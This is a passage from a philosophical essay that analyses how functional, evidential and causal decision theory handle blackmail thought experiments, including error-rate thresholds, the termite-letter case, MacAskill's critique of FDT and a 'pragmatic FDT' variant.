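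The example also weakens a natural reason for expecting false alarms to be rare, which is that the blackmailer incriminates herself whenever a victim refuses and so should be careful not to threaten refusers. She cares about the share of her letters that bring in money, and when refusers are a small minority, that share can stay high even if she is careless about threatening them. In the case with 500 false alarms, she sends 990,500 letters, and about 99.95% of the recipients pay. She collects $990 million and loses $500 million, for a net gain of $490 million. She can be "quite sure" of every recipient, as Yudkowsky and Soares require, and still threaten 5% of the people who would refuse.

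### When the demand is small

The threshold depends on the ratio of the payment to the damage. The table gives it for several pairs of sums, including those in Soares and Fallenstein's stock-trading case. The third column assumes that the blackmailer never overlooks a payer, and the last assumes that she is equally accurate about payers and refusers.

| Payment | Damage | Refuse if false alarms are below | Refuse if overall accuracy is above |
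|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |
| $1 | $100,000 | 0.001% | 99.999% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 unit | 9 units | 11.1% | 90% |
| $100 million | $150 million | 66.7% | 60% |
| $99,000 | $100,000 | 99% | 50.3% |

The stock-trading agent can justify refusing even when the predictor is far from perfect. If the researcher threatens all the agents that would pay, it should refuse even if she also threatens half of those that would refuse. But the person asked for $1 should refuse only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million.

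The predictor's error rate matters to Schwarz's complaint that it would be insane to accept ruin to save a dollar. Schwarz doesn't give ruin a dollar value, but suppose it is $1,000,000. The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example has a false-alarm rate of 0.09%, so refusing her $1 demand costs $900 on average, and a follower of FDT would pay. If the rate were one in ten million, refusing would cost 10 cents on average, and a follower of FDT would refuse. If she erred only once in a trillion trillion times, a follower of FDT would refuse to give her even a cent.

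A commenter named James made the general point under Schwarz's post in October 2022. He thought the example relied on a sound intuition, that a demand for $1 backed by a threat of $100,000 is worth meeting and a demand for $99,000 backed by the same threat probably isn't. But he objected that FDT is consistent with this intuition. If the blackmailer sometimes threatens people regardless of what they would do, FDT recommends paying when the demand is small enough, and how small depends on her error rate. The table shows that paying $1 to avoid a $100,000 loss is justified once she threatens more than one refuser in 100,000.

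Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying the $1, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is. But he pointed out a possible case in which she is highly but not perfectly reliable and FDT recommends refusing. James had quoted him as assuming only that the blackmailer is not infallible, whereas the current version of the post also describes her as "extremely reliable". The addition matters because FDT recommends paying some fallible blackmailers and refusing to pay others.

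The exchange doesn't refute Schwarz's objection, since he needs only one case in which FDT gives what he considers insane advice, but it narrows the range of cases he can use. With a $1 demand, "extremely reliable" has to mean a false-alarm rate below one in a million, which is far lower than anyone can establish for a real blackmailer.

Fiona would also have to be extraordinarily confident about that rate. The cost of refusing rises in proportion to *a*, so if she is unsure of *a*, she can use her average estimate of it from before the letter came, because FDT has her leave the letter out of the expectation. Suppose she was 99.999% sure that the blackmailer never sends false alarms, but allowed a one in 100,000 chance that the blackmailer threatens everyone. Her average estimate of the false-alarm rate is one in 100,000. Refusing costs $10 on average and paying costs $1, so she pays.

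A defender of FDT can use this to offer an explanation of why refusing seems so obviously wrong. People judge the $1 case with instincts formed in blackmail cases where nobody can predict behavior that well, and Fiona would pay in those cases too. But this doesn't show that the instinct is mistaken in the case Schwarz intends, where the error rate is known and low enough that Fiona refuses, while Schwarz still says she should pay.

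### Where the advice changes

FDT therefore has no general rule against paying blackmailers. Its advice depends on four numbers, and a small change in one of them can reverse it. In the main example with no misses, refusing is better by $1 on average if the false-alarm rate is 0.0999%, and paying is better by $1 if the rate is 0.1001%. An FDT agent who is already holding the letter would refuse and lose $1,000,000 at the lower rate, but pay and lose only $1,000 at the higher one.

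A jump of this kind isn't a defect in itself. Any theory that recommends the option with the higher expected utility will switch its advice when the ranking of two options reverses, and near the switch the two are almost equally good by the theory's own measure. This case is unusual because the measure includes all the cases in which no letter comes, while the person following the advice is in one of the few where it did. If she misjudges a rate near the threshold, she risks a dollar by her prior expected utility but $999,000 by the figures that Eve and Carl use.

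Eve and Carl have no such threshold. Once they have the letter, they pay whenever the payment is smaller than the damage, whether the blackmailer threatens one refuser in a billion or all of them. They would pay $99,000, or even $99,999, to avoid losing $100,000. Fiona would refuse the demand for $99,000 unless the blackmailer threatened at least 99% of refusers. So when the demand is large relative to the threat, the theories disagree even about quite poor predictors. Refusing also looks far less strange in these cases, because an agent who refuses to pay $99,000 is only $1,000 worse off if the threat is carried out, and a policy of refusing will usually have spared her the whole demand.

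### A predictor who never errs

If *a* is zero, Fiona refuses every demand, however small, as long as the blackmailer threatens at least some of the people who would pay. She loses nothing by refusing, because no refuser ever gets a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares first state the problem with a perfect predictor, yet they ask the reader to imagine that the agent has received the letter.

It is easy to imagine Eve or Carl receiving a blackmail letter, since they would pay and therefore do get letters. It is contradictory to imagine Fiona receiving one from an infallible blackmailer, who never threatens anyone who will refuse, as she will.

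In January 2019 a commenter called artifax made this point against Schwarz. Artifax argued that if you get a letter from an infallible blackmailer, you can be certain that you will not follow FDT, so the theory can't be faulted for the ruin of someone who refuses to pay in that position. Artifax also derived a similar contradiction for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which a million dollars equals nothing.

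Artifax supported this with a claim by Soares that "*all* decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions". The same idea gave the 2017 post *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* its title. A simple program that chooses between $1 and $100 illustrates it. The program models what would follow from each choice, ranks the results and outputs the choice that ranks highest, so supposing that it takes the $1 contradicts how it works. Soares thinks this is the whole point of writing such a program, and that choosing well means being built so that the worse outcomes are inconsistent with what one is.

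Applied to an infallible blackmailer who also never overlooks a payer, the view gives Fiona three outcomes to consider.

1. A letter comes and she pays, at a cost of $1,000.
2. No letter comes, and she loses nothing.
3. A letter comes and she refuses, at a cost of $1,000,000.

Because the blackmailer is infallible, Fiona can't get a letter and then refuse to pay. If her decision function outputs "pay", she gets a letter and loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", no letter comes and she loses nothing. She can't lose $1,000,000, because that would require her to refuse after getting a letter.

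Carl can reply that the question has become empty. Soares recommends that someone holding the letter refuse to pay, but everyone who receives such a letter is going to pay, and the people who would follow the advice never receive one. One can still judge a theory by everything it recommends, including what it recommends in positions its followers can't be in, or one can credit it for keeping its followers out of those positions. Artifax and Soares take the second view, but the case of an infallible blackmailer can't settle the disagreement, because no one in it ever refuses.

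According to *If you're in a situation, then it must be possible?*, a LessWrong discussion, it is meaningless to ask what an agent does in an impossible situation, but meaningful to ask what it does when given an impossible input. An input is anything that can be fed to a decision procedure, such as a letter. To make her prediction, the blackmailer has to consider what Fiona's procedure would output if given the letter. That output can be "refuse", which can keep the letter from ever arriving.

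One participant objected to using words like "impossible" and "meaningless" outside their ordinary senses. The objection has some merit, because nothing about the letter looks impossible. The letter is inconsistent only with a refusal to pay, so if Fiona decides to pay, her situation was never impossible. Until she has decided, she can't use her refusal as a premise to prove that she isn't really seeing the letter.

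The distinction rescues the question but changes its meaning. "Should she pay?" now has to mean "Which output should her decision procedure have for this input?" It can't mean "Would this person, who has a letter, do better by paying or by refusing?", because no one with a letter is going to refuse. Soares has a clear answer to the new question, since the output determines whether the letter comes. Carl would give the same answer if he were designing an agent for the blackmailer to inspect. He would object only to calling it an answer about what to do once the letter has arrived.

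Schwarz replied to artifax that all of his cases involve fallible predictors, so the argument from contradiction doesn't apply to his example. Artifax had already accepted that improbable cases differ from impossible ones, writing that one shouldn't dismiss a thought experiment because its premises are unlikely. The remaining defence was that refusing does better more often than it does worse. This is a claim about averages, so it depends on the threshold for the predictor's error rate.

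Soares's account also has to change once the blackmailer can err, because refusing then makes the ruinous outcome rare rather than logically impossible. Suppose she threatens one refuser in a billion. A policy of refusing the $1,000 demand then costs a tenth of a cent on average, and FDT still recommends refusing, as it did against an infallible blackmailer. But among a trillion people who would refuse, about a thousand get letters. Each of them can ask whether to pay without contradiction, and each will lose $1,000,000 by following Fiona's advice to refuse.

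## Why does evidential decision theory alone pay in the termite letter case?

In Mechanical Blackmail, Eve and Carl both pay once they have the letter. Soares and Fallenstein also devised a stock market case, Evidential Blackmail, in which Eve pays and Carl refuses. Later papers on FDT change the setting to a termite infestation and call the case XOR Blackmail, after the "exclusive or" of logic, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

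In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether the rumour is true. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out, and also predicts how the owner would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter if exactly one of these statements is true:

1. The house has no termites, and the owner will pay on receiving the letter.
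2. The house has termites, and the owner will not pay on receiving the letter.

The predictor explains this rule in the letter but doesn't say which of the statements is true. The owner then has to decide whether to pay. "Blackmail" is a loose name for this, because the predictor makes no threat. She didn't bring the termites, if there are any, and she won't remove them if she is paid.

In an exchange MIRI published in 2017, Soares starts from four possible worlds, since the letter may or may not come and the house may or may not have termites. If the predictor is infallible, only two of these are possible for someone who would pay, and only the other two are possible for someone who would refuse.

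| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Owner would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Owner would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

The owner's choice determines her row in the table but doesn't affect the column, which depends on whether she has termites. Let *p* be the probability of termites before any letter comes. A refuser's expected loss is *p* × $1,000,000. A payer has the same expected loss from termites, but she also pays $1,000 whenever her house is sound, which adds (1 − *p*) × $1,000.

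### Why Eve pays

Eve conditions on having received the letter and on each possible act. If she pays, the first statement must be true, so she has no termites and loses only $1,000. If she refuses, the second must be true, so she has termites and loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, correctly believing that her house has no termites.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) pays because of a correlation that comes entirely from how the predictor chooses whom to write to. In the whole population, payers have termites exactly as often as refusers do. But the predictor writes only to payers without termites and refusers with them, so among people who receive a letter, paying correlates perfectly with having no termites. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls this correlation spurious and uses the case to support the philosopher David Lewis's complaint that EDT recommends "an irrational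 policy of managing the news".

The policy can be very expensive. In the stock-market version, an artificial agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, an expected loss of $600,000. The researcher asks for $100 million. An agent that follows EDT will get the message whenever there is no scandal, 99.6% of the time, so its willingness to pay adds $99.6 million to its expected loss. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any competent predictor who knows Eve can extract money from her by sending her carefully designed good news.

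### Why Carl and Fiona refuse

Carl holds fixed whatever his act can't influence, including whether he has termites. However likely he thinks termites are after reading the letter, paying leaves him $1,000 poorer, so he refuses.

Fiona intervenes on her decision function, whose output affects both her own act and when the letter comes. If she would pay, the letter comes when her house is sound, and if she would refuse, it comes when she has termites. The probability of termites would still be *p* if she paid, so she sees no reason to spend $1,000.

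Suppose Fiona and Carl both have termites, receive the letter and refuse to pay. They differ in what they think would have happened if they had paid. Fiona thinks the predictor would have foreseen it and sent no letter. Carl thinks he would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost $1,000 as well. He is again imagining a mistake by an infallible predictor, but here it does him no harm.

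The calculation for Fiona in *Cheating Death in Damascus* needs a small correction because it subtracts $1,000 for paying whether or not she has termites, which makes refusing better by $1,000. But if the predictor is infallible, someone who would pay never gets a letter when she has termites, and so never pays in that case. Refusing is therefore better by (1 − *p*) × $1,000, where *p* is the probability of termites, so it is still better unless termites are certain.

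Soares also says that, even after the letter arrives, it is false that there will be no termites if one pays. This goes too far, because everyone who receives a letter from an infallible predictor and pays does have a house without termites. The statement is therefore true in its ordinary sense, although paying makes no difference to whether there are termites. Eve agrees that it makes no difference, but doesn't think this matters to her choice.

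### When the predictor errs

Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor for simplicity and call the fallible case a "trivial exercise" for the reader. Suppose the predictor always knows whether there are termites, but mispredicts the owner's response with probability *e*, whether or not there are termites and whichever response she would give. A payer now gets a letter if her house is sound and the prediction is right, or if she has termites and the prediction is wrong. Her extra expected loss is

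$$\$1{,}000 \times \big[(1-p)(1-e) + p\,e\big]$$

The part in square brackets is Fiona's chance of getting a letter. Since this can't be negative, paying is never the better policy, and she refuses at every error rate. This holds even if the predictor isn't equally accurate about payers and refusers, because a payer's extra loss is always $1,000 times her chance of getting a letter.

Eve does care about the error rate. She pays if refusing would raise her probability of termites by more than 0.001, which is the payment divided by the damage. If *p* is 0.5, her probability of termites, given the letter, is *e* if she pays and 1 − *e* if she refuses. She therefore pays when

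$$1 - 2e > 0.001$$

An agent that follows EDT pays any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time, the same accuracy at which it starts taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If only 1% of houses have termites, it pays once the accuracy exceeds about 51.3%. In the stock-market version, where the scandal is very unlikely and the demand is two thirds of the loss, it pays only if the researcher errs less than about 0.2% of the time.

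An imperfect predictor also makes it easier to see what each theory compares. The next table shows 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, half of whom have termites, when the predictor is wrong 10% of the time.

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, termites | 50, losing $1,001,000 each | 450, losing $1,000,000 each |
| Letter, no termites | 450, losing $1,000 each | 50, losing nothing |
| No letter, termites | 450, losing $1,000,000 each | 50, losing $1,000,000 each |
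| No letter, no termites | 50, losing nothing | 450, losing nothing |
| Average loss among those with a letter | $101,000 | $900,000 |
| Average loss among all 1,000 | $500,500 | $500,000 |

Eve compares the averages for people with a letter, and among them payers do far better. Carl compares payers and refusers within each of the first two rows. In both rows the refusers are $1,000 better off, and they do worse on average only because far more of the refusers with letters have termites. Fiona compares the averages for all 1,000 people, and on average refusing is better by $500.

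### The contrast with Mechanical Blackmail

In Mechanical Blackmail, every false alarm ruins a refuser, so Fiona refuses only if false alarms are rare enough. In the termite case, a refuser who gets a letter because the predictor made a mistake has a sound house and loses nothing. Refusing causes no disasters there, so Fiona doesn't have to weigh them against the money she usually saves by refusing.

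Carl changes his answer for a similar reason. Paying $1,000 would stop the program in Mechanical Blackmail, but would do nothing about termites. For him and for Fiona, refusing the termite letter is the better choice both before and after it arrives. XOR Blackmail therefore counts against EDT but gives little support to Fiona's refusal in Mechanical Blackmail, where she accepts a loss she could still prevent. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses other cases to argue against CDT.

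Fiona's refusal depends on the prediction having no effect on whether her house has termites. Suppose instead that an infallible predictor puts termites in the house of every owner predicted to refuse, then writes to all the owners. Fiona would then pay, because in her hypotheticals paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. Eve would pay too. Carl would refuse, because by the time he reads the letter, his decision can't affect whether he has termites.

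### Does self-knowledge remove the correlation?

Defenders of EDT have a standard way to handle misleading correlations. In an older example, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking does no harm. Eve seems bound to give up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Ellery Eells replied that she can already feel the craving. Once she has taken this "tickle" into account, smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion, so she may as well smoke.

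Soares and Fallenstein say that this defence doesn't apply to their case, and Yudkowsky and Soares add that Eve pays even if she knows herself perfectly. They are right if the predictor is infallible. Termites don't affect what Eve wants, so she has no craving to notice. However sure she is that she is inclined to pay, refusing would still mean that the predictor had foreseen the refusal and that the house had termites.

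With a fallible predictor, whether Eve pays depends on what causes the errors. Suppose the predictor goes by Eve's inclination, and errs only when she acts against it. If Eve knows that she was inclined to pay, she can infer that the predictor expected payment. Since she got the letter, she must then have no termites, whatever she now does. Paying would only lose her $1,000, so she refuses. She would also refuse if she knew that she had been inclined to refuse, since she would then have termites either way. But if the predictor forecasts her final act directly and makes occasional random mistakes, she can't fully infer the prediction from her inclination. Her act is still evidence about termites, and she pays if the mistakes are rare enough. So the fallible case is not quite as trivial as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

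The same distinction affects the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's proposal that Eve should choose an option only if she would still prefer it supposing she had decided on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say this doesn't help, because Eve pays even when she knows that she is going to pay. That holds if the predictor infallibly foresees the act itself. But if the predictor foresees only the decision, then supposing that Eve has decided to pay makes it certain that her house is sound, and she would then prefer not to pay.

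Philosophers are still working on repairs of this kind. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) examines the limits of Simon Huttegger's approach, in which the agent's deliberation brings the evidential and causal recommendations together. It focuses on unstable problems, where each option looks worse the more confident the agent is of choosing it. The termite case isn't unstable in that way. There, Eve needs to learn from her deliberation what the predictor predicted.

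### Is paying a mistake for someone who holds the letter?

An evidentialist can also accept that Eve pays and deny that this is a mistake. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, advises people to consider what their decisions reveal rather than what they cause. By that standard Eve does well, because she wants to be one of the letter recipients who turn out to have no termites, and if the predictor is infallible, all of those recipients pay.

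Lewis also compared followers of EDT to ostriches, which proverbially hide from bad news. According to Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), Ahmed prefers to keep that label for theories that recommend changing one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it would be no evidence that anything had improved. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Eve, because paying gives her a true belief about her house.

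Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but still think EDT mismanages the news. They regard XOR Blackmail as evidence for this, but consider their own case stronger because it needs no exotic predictor. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture a prisoner named John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light, which is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. The captors then erase his memory of the round, and he is certain he would choose the same way each time.

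If John doesn't pay, seeing red makes him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, his confidence falls to about 86.7%, because he may be in the second round and have rigged the light himself. (For these figures, the light is bright in one round and dim in the other, which avoids a dispute about how to reason from repeated experiences.) Under EDT, John should therefore pay, although paying has no effect on the coin.

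In the termite letter case, the evidentialist's best reply was Eve's point that among people who hold a letter, payers end up richer. That reply fails here because, among prisoners who see red at least once, the captors torture about 84% of both payers and non-payers. Payers look better off only if one counts sightings of red instead of prisoners, because each payer who rigs the light adds to the sightings.

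Eve's decision to pay also conflicts with what she wanted before the termite letter arrived. If *p* is 0.5 and the predictor is infallible, she would have paid up to $500 beforehand to bind herself to refuse, or to have someone intercept her post. She can answer that the letter gives her new information, and that she should choose by what she knows now. Carl can't consistently reject that answer, because he says the same when he pays in Mechanical Blackmail after wishing he could have bound himself to refuse. He can only object that her $1,000 does nothing about the termites, while his stops a program from ruining him.

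## What must link the predictor to the agent?

Fiona refuses the termite letter because her decision cannot affect the termites. The same reasoning can lead her to pay a blackmailer, even one who almost never errs. So far, the false-alarm rate *a* has stood for both the share of refusers who get a letter and the probability that Fiona would get one if her decision procedure's output were "refuse". These numbers can be very different, and her calculation uses only the second. They agree only if the prediction depends on her procedure in the right way.

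### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this kind of dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, and neither affects the other. But if both work properly and somebody enters 6288 + 1048 in each, both will show 7336, and anyone who sees one answer can be fairly sure of the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function.

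The two systems need no common history. They could be on different sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of the required link. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her note depends on its output, because she would have written something else if the output had been different. Correlation alone is not enough. If her calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

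In Mechanical Blackmail, Fiona's decision procedure and the blackmailer's model of it are like two calculators working out the same sum. The model may be a computer simulation, a set of notes or a picture in the blackmailer's head. Mistakes in the model weaken the dependence between the two but don't remove it, just as a calculator that is occasionally wrong is still good evidence about a sum.

Unlike the color of the scribe's calculator, the output of a fixed function could not have been different. If Fiona's function outputs "refuse" when its input is a letter, that output is as necessary as 6288 + 1048 equaling 7336. To consider paying, she therefore has to suppose something logically impossible, which philosophers call a counterpossible. Under FDT, she imagines that everything that depends on the output changes with it and everything else stays the same.

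### Three equally accurate blackmailers

Suppose three blackmailers have identical records. Each threatens everyone who would pay and one in 10,000 of those who would refuse, and the sums are the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000. By the threshold formula, refusing costs $100 on average and paying costs $1,000, so it seems Fiona should refuse all three.

One blackmailer simulates her victim's reasoning and errs only when the computer malfunctions. If Fiona's procedure outputs "refuse", the simulation does too, so Fiona gets a letter only after such a malfunction, one time in 10,000. The formula therefore applies, and she refuses to pay.

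Another blackmailer goes by nationality. The philosopher Will MacAskill (2019) describes a predictor of this sort in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. For a blackmail version, suppose that everyone who would pay is English, and that all but one in 10,000 of those who would refuse are Scottish. The blackmailer writes to every English person with a secret and to no Scots. Her record is as good as the simulator's, but if Fiona is English, a letter will come whatever her procedure outputs:

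$$P(\text{letter} \mid \text{refuser}) = 0.0001 \qquad P\big(\text{letter} \mid do(F_{\text{letter}} = \text{refuse})\big) = 1$$

The figure on the left describes refusers in general, most of whom are Scottish, and the one on the right describes Fiona. Refusing would cost her $1,000,000, so she pays, as Carl does.

The third blackmailer has known Fiona for twenty years and judges her by her character. If the blackmailer predicts Fiona's choice by working through Fiona's reasons, she has a mental model of Fiona, and Fiona should treat her much like the simulator. But the blackmailer may rely only on Fiona's timid manner, which might have been the same whatever Fiona's procedure outputs for a blackmail letter. Or she may know that Fiona once gave in to a bullying landlord. That was an output of the same procedure for a different input, and Schwarz asks whether a follower of FDT should hold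 such outputs fixed when she supposes a different output for the blackmail letter. Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for deciding this.

| How the blackmailer predicts | Chance of a letter if Fiona's output is "refuse" | Average cost of refusing | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates her reasoning | 0.01% | $100 | Refuse |
| Knows her character | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Goes by nationality (Fiona is English) | 100% | $1,000,000 | Pay |

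Paying costs $1,000 in every row, so Fiona should refuse the old acquaintance only if there is less than a 0.1% chance that she would still have looked like someone who pays if her output were to refuse. It isn't enough that a different output would probably have shown in her character, because even at a 1% chance, refusing costs $10,000 on average.

A commenter on Schwarz's post concluded that, in general, a follower of FDT has to know how a predictor makes its predictions and why they sometimes fail, whereas a follower of CDT can manage without this information.

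The nationality method also works only while most people don't reason as Fiona does. If every Scot followed FDT and knew the blackmailer's method, they would all be willing to pay, yet the blackmailer would pass them over.

### Most predictors simulate nobody

MacAskill objects that most real predictors would resemble the one who relies on nationality. A predictor might know how you have acted in the past, or might paint the transparent box green because green is your favourite colour and you will struggle to leave the box behind. Crude methods like these can be enough for a Newcomb problem, which only requires a predictor who does better than chance. On the natural reading of FDT, such methods rely on mere correlations, so the theory's followers would take both boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. Yet the intuition that one should take a single box was supposed to be a main reason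 for adopting FDT.

Abram Demski, who works on related decision theories, suggested to MacAskill that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this result. MacAskill replied that this would remove much of the motivation for FDT, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

That is fair for an agent who knows only the predictor's record, but less convincing when she also knows its method. An Englishwoman who knows that the predictor leaves the box empty for all English people has little reason to leave the $1,000 behind, since she gets nothing if she takes only that box. Fiona also needs the restriction to refuse the termite letter, so it isn't an arbitrary addition to FDT.

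This greatly narrows FDT's protection against blackmail. Fiona refuses to pay blackmailers who model her reasoning, but she pays those who predict her equally well by cruder means. A blackmailer who wanted money from followers of FDT would therefore do better to rely on an outward sign and avoid learning how they think.

### Where mere correlation ends

MacAskill's next objection is that FDT's advice would change abruptly at an arbitrary point. He imagines a physical process, like the lesion in the smoking case, that tends both to make people take one box and to put money in the opaque box. If the process puts the money there directly, FDT advises taking both boxes. Suppose instead that an onlooker examines the process, sees that it will make you take one box, and puts the money there herself. A follower of FDT will then presumably want to take one box. MacAskill asks why the onlooker should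 make such a difference, and what FDT would advise if she barely understood what she was doing.

A follower of FDT can deny that the onlooker makes any difference. The onlooker examines only the process, which would have been the same whatever the agent's procedure had output, so the agent should take both boxes with or without the onlooker. MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. He describes a series of cases in which the process becomes more complicated and more like an agent, until it is a full predictor. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change would have to reverse FDT's advice.

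This differs from the reversal at an error rate of 0.1%, where paying and refusing cost almost the same. Every blackmailer in a series like MacAskill's could have the same error rate, yet if dependence is all or nothing, the average cost of refusing would drop from $1,000,000 to $100 between one blackmailer and the next.

It need not do so if dependence comes in degrees. Fiona's chance of getting a letter despite an output of "refuse" could then fall gradually from 100% to 0.01% as the dependence grew stronger, and her advice would change at 0.1%, where the two options are equally good. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have degrees in mind when they say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence. But they give no way to measure it, and without one nobody can fill in the middle row of the table.

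### Which algorithm is running?

Even a complete simulation might not settle whether the predictor is running the agent's algorithm. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might compute a sum and then output the negative of the answer, or it might compute the same thing as ours in a country where the minus sign marks positive numbers. MacAskill thinks no further fact determines which algorithm it runs, and the answer depends on how we choose to read the display. By the same argument, the blackmailer's computer runs Fiona's algorithm under one interpretation and a different algorithm under another, so FDT's advice depends on the interpretation.

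The minus signs seem harmless in themselves, since the display's effect depends on how the blackmailer uses it. If a simulation prints "pay" whenever Fiona would refuse, a blackmailer who knows this will read it correctly, and whether Fiona gets the letter still depends on what her procedure outputs.

MacAskill raises a more troublesome objection about computation in general. Most accounts of what it means for a physical system to run an algorithm rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and many mappings are usually available. If some process in the US economy happened to match Fiona's algorithm under one of them, she would have to imagine the economy changing whenever she imagined a different decision. Those economic effects could outweigh the $1,000 she is meant to be considering.

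Demski replied in the comments that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories, so some of the vagueness was deliberate. He recommended looking at UDT, which is more definite. For a single-player problem that specifies every possible sequence of moves and its probability, UDT can rank the policies without assuming anything mathematically false. That is enough for Mechanical Blackmail, where the letter depends on the agent's policy by definition, but it doesn't help Fiona find out whether a particular blackmailer fits that description.

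### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Schwarz raises a difficulty that would remain even if everyone agreed about which algorithm was running. Mathematicians arguing by contradiction might suppose that there is a largest prime number, derive an absurdity, and conclude that there isn't one. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If Fiona treated the option she will reject in this way, she could prove both that a letter would come and that no letter would come, along with any other claim.

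She might refuse to draw all these consequences. Presumably she stays certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing this, since otherwise she couldn't calculate anything. But arithmetic settles what her function outputs, so it entails that the supposition is false. She would then be certain of both the arithmetic and a supposition that contradicts it. No ordinary probability function allows this, because whatever follows from a certainty must also have probability 1. Schwarz adds that Joyce's theorem assumes probabilities that remain coherent under supposition, which gives him another reason to doubt that the theorem covers FDT.

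Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is likely to be a contradiction. This only partly answers Schwarz, because mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, while Fiona may be almost certain what her procedure outputs and must still suppose the opposite.

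Yudkowsky and Soares do better when they say that Fiona needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would change if her procedure had a different output. In their formula, she follows only the arrows that lead from $F_{\text{letter}}$, and none of them leads to the rules of arithmetic, so she never reaches the contradiction. The problem is then how to find the arrows. Pearl has explained how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares call finding the non-causal ones perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

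They also consider having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is close to Schwarz's suggestion that she imagine being the kind of agent who refuses. They answer that she would gain nothing by this, because she would still have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function makes predictions that fit the other one. This seems to dismiss the idea too quickly in the case of blackmail. If Fiona had always been a different kind of agent, a blackmailer who studied her would have found different evidence, for ordinary causal reasons. Their answer is stronger when the other party is a psychological twin who reasons as she does but has never been influenced by her.

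### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT, a variant from July 2026, uses neither a definition of when two algorithms are the same nor a theory of impossible suppositions. An agent who follows it takes four steps.

1. She finds the act that CDT recommends and its expected utility. This is her default.
2. She searches for likely correspondences between her own decision process and other parts of the world. Two processes correspond if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one makes it match the other.
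3. For each correspondence, she finds the policy that would do best if her adopting it also set the output of the matching process. She weights the result by the probability that the correspondence is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT supposes.
4. She adopts the best of these policies if it beats the default. If none does, she follows CDT.

The search uses ordinary methods for judging whether two processes compute the same function. Identical code on two machines is an easy case. Two different sorting programs can correspond because they turn the same lists into the same results, and two negotiators might correspond only in how they respond to a low offer. If the agent can't look inside a process, she can give it many inputs and look for one where it behaves differently from her own. She can also use randomised trials to test whether a supposed predictor responds to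 decisions or only to something correlated with them, such as a gene.

A correspondence must also be exploitable: the agent must understand it well enough to gain by acting on it. This requirement resolves MacAskill's examples fairly easily. The foreign calculator corresponds to ours once someone relabels the minus signs, and nobody has proposed a usable correspondence between one person's brain and the US economy. Fiona's policy can't set her nationality, so she falls back on CDT and pays the blackmailer who predicts her behavior from it.

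The designer of pragmatic FDT accepts that its advice can change abruptly, and can do so more often than MacAskill supposed. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes both boxes if the predictor relies on her nationality. She usually does the same against a shrewd person whose gut feeling isn't sensitive enough, but takes one box if the predictor truly simulates her. If she can tell whether she is in the simulation, her best policy is to take one box inside it and both boxes in reality. On this view, the changes aren't arbitrary, because they occur when a usable correspondence between predictor and agent appears or changes.

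The equivalent policy in blackmail is to refuse in the simulation and pay if a real letter comes anyway. With one false alarm in 10,000, this costs ten cents on average, compared with $100 for refusing every time. But if the victim can recognise the simulation, the blackmailer isn't predicting the victim accurately, so this is no longer the original problem.

The weighting in the third step makes the jumps less abrupt, but also makes refusal hard to justify. Let *r* be the probability that the blackmailer's prediction really corresponds to Fiona's decision process. If it does, refusing costs *aD* on average. If it doesn't, and Fiona works out the causal default with the letter in her hand, refusing costs the full *D*. Paying costs *c* in both cases, so she refuses only if

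$$r\,aD + (1-r)\,D < c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad r > \frac{1-c/D}{1-a}$$

With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, Fiona should refuse only if *r* exceeds about 99.91%. She would pay if she thought there was even a 1% chance that the blackmailer was relying on some outward sign. She could hardly ever be confident enough to refuse the character judge.

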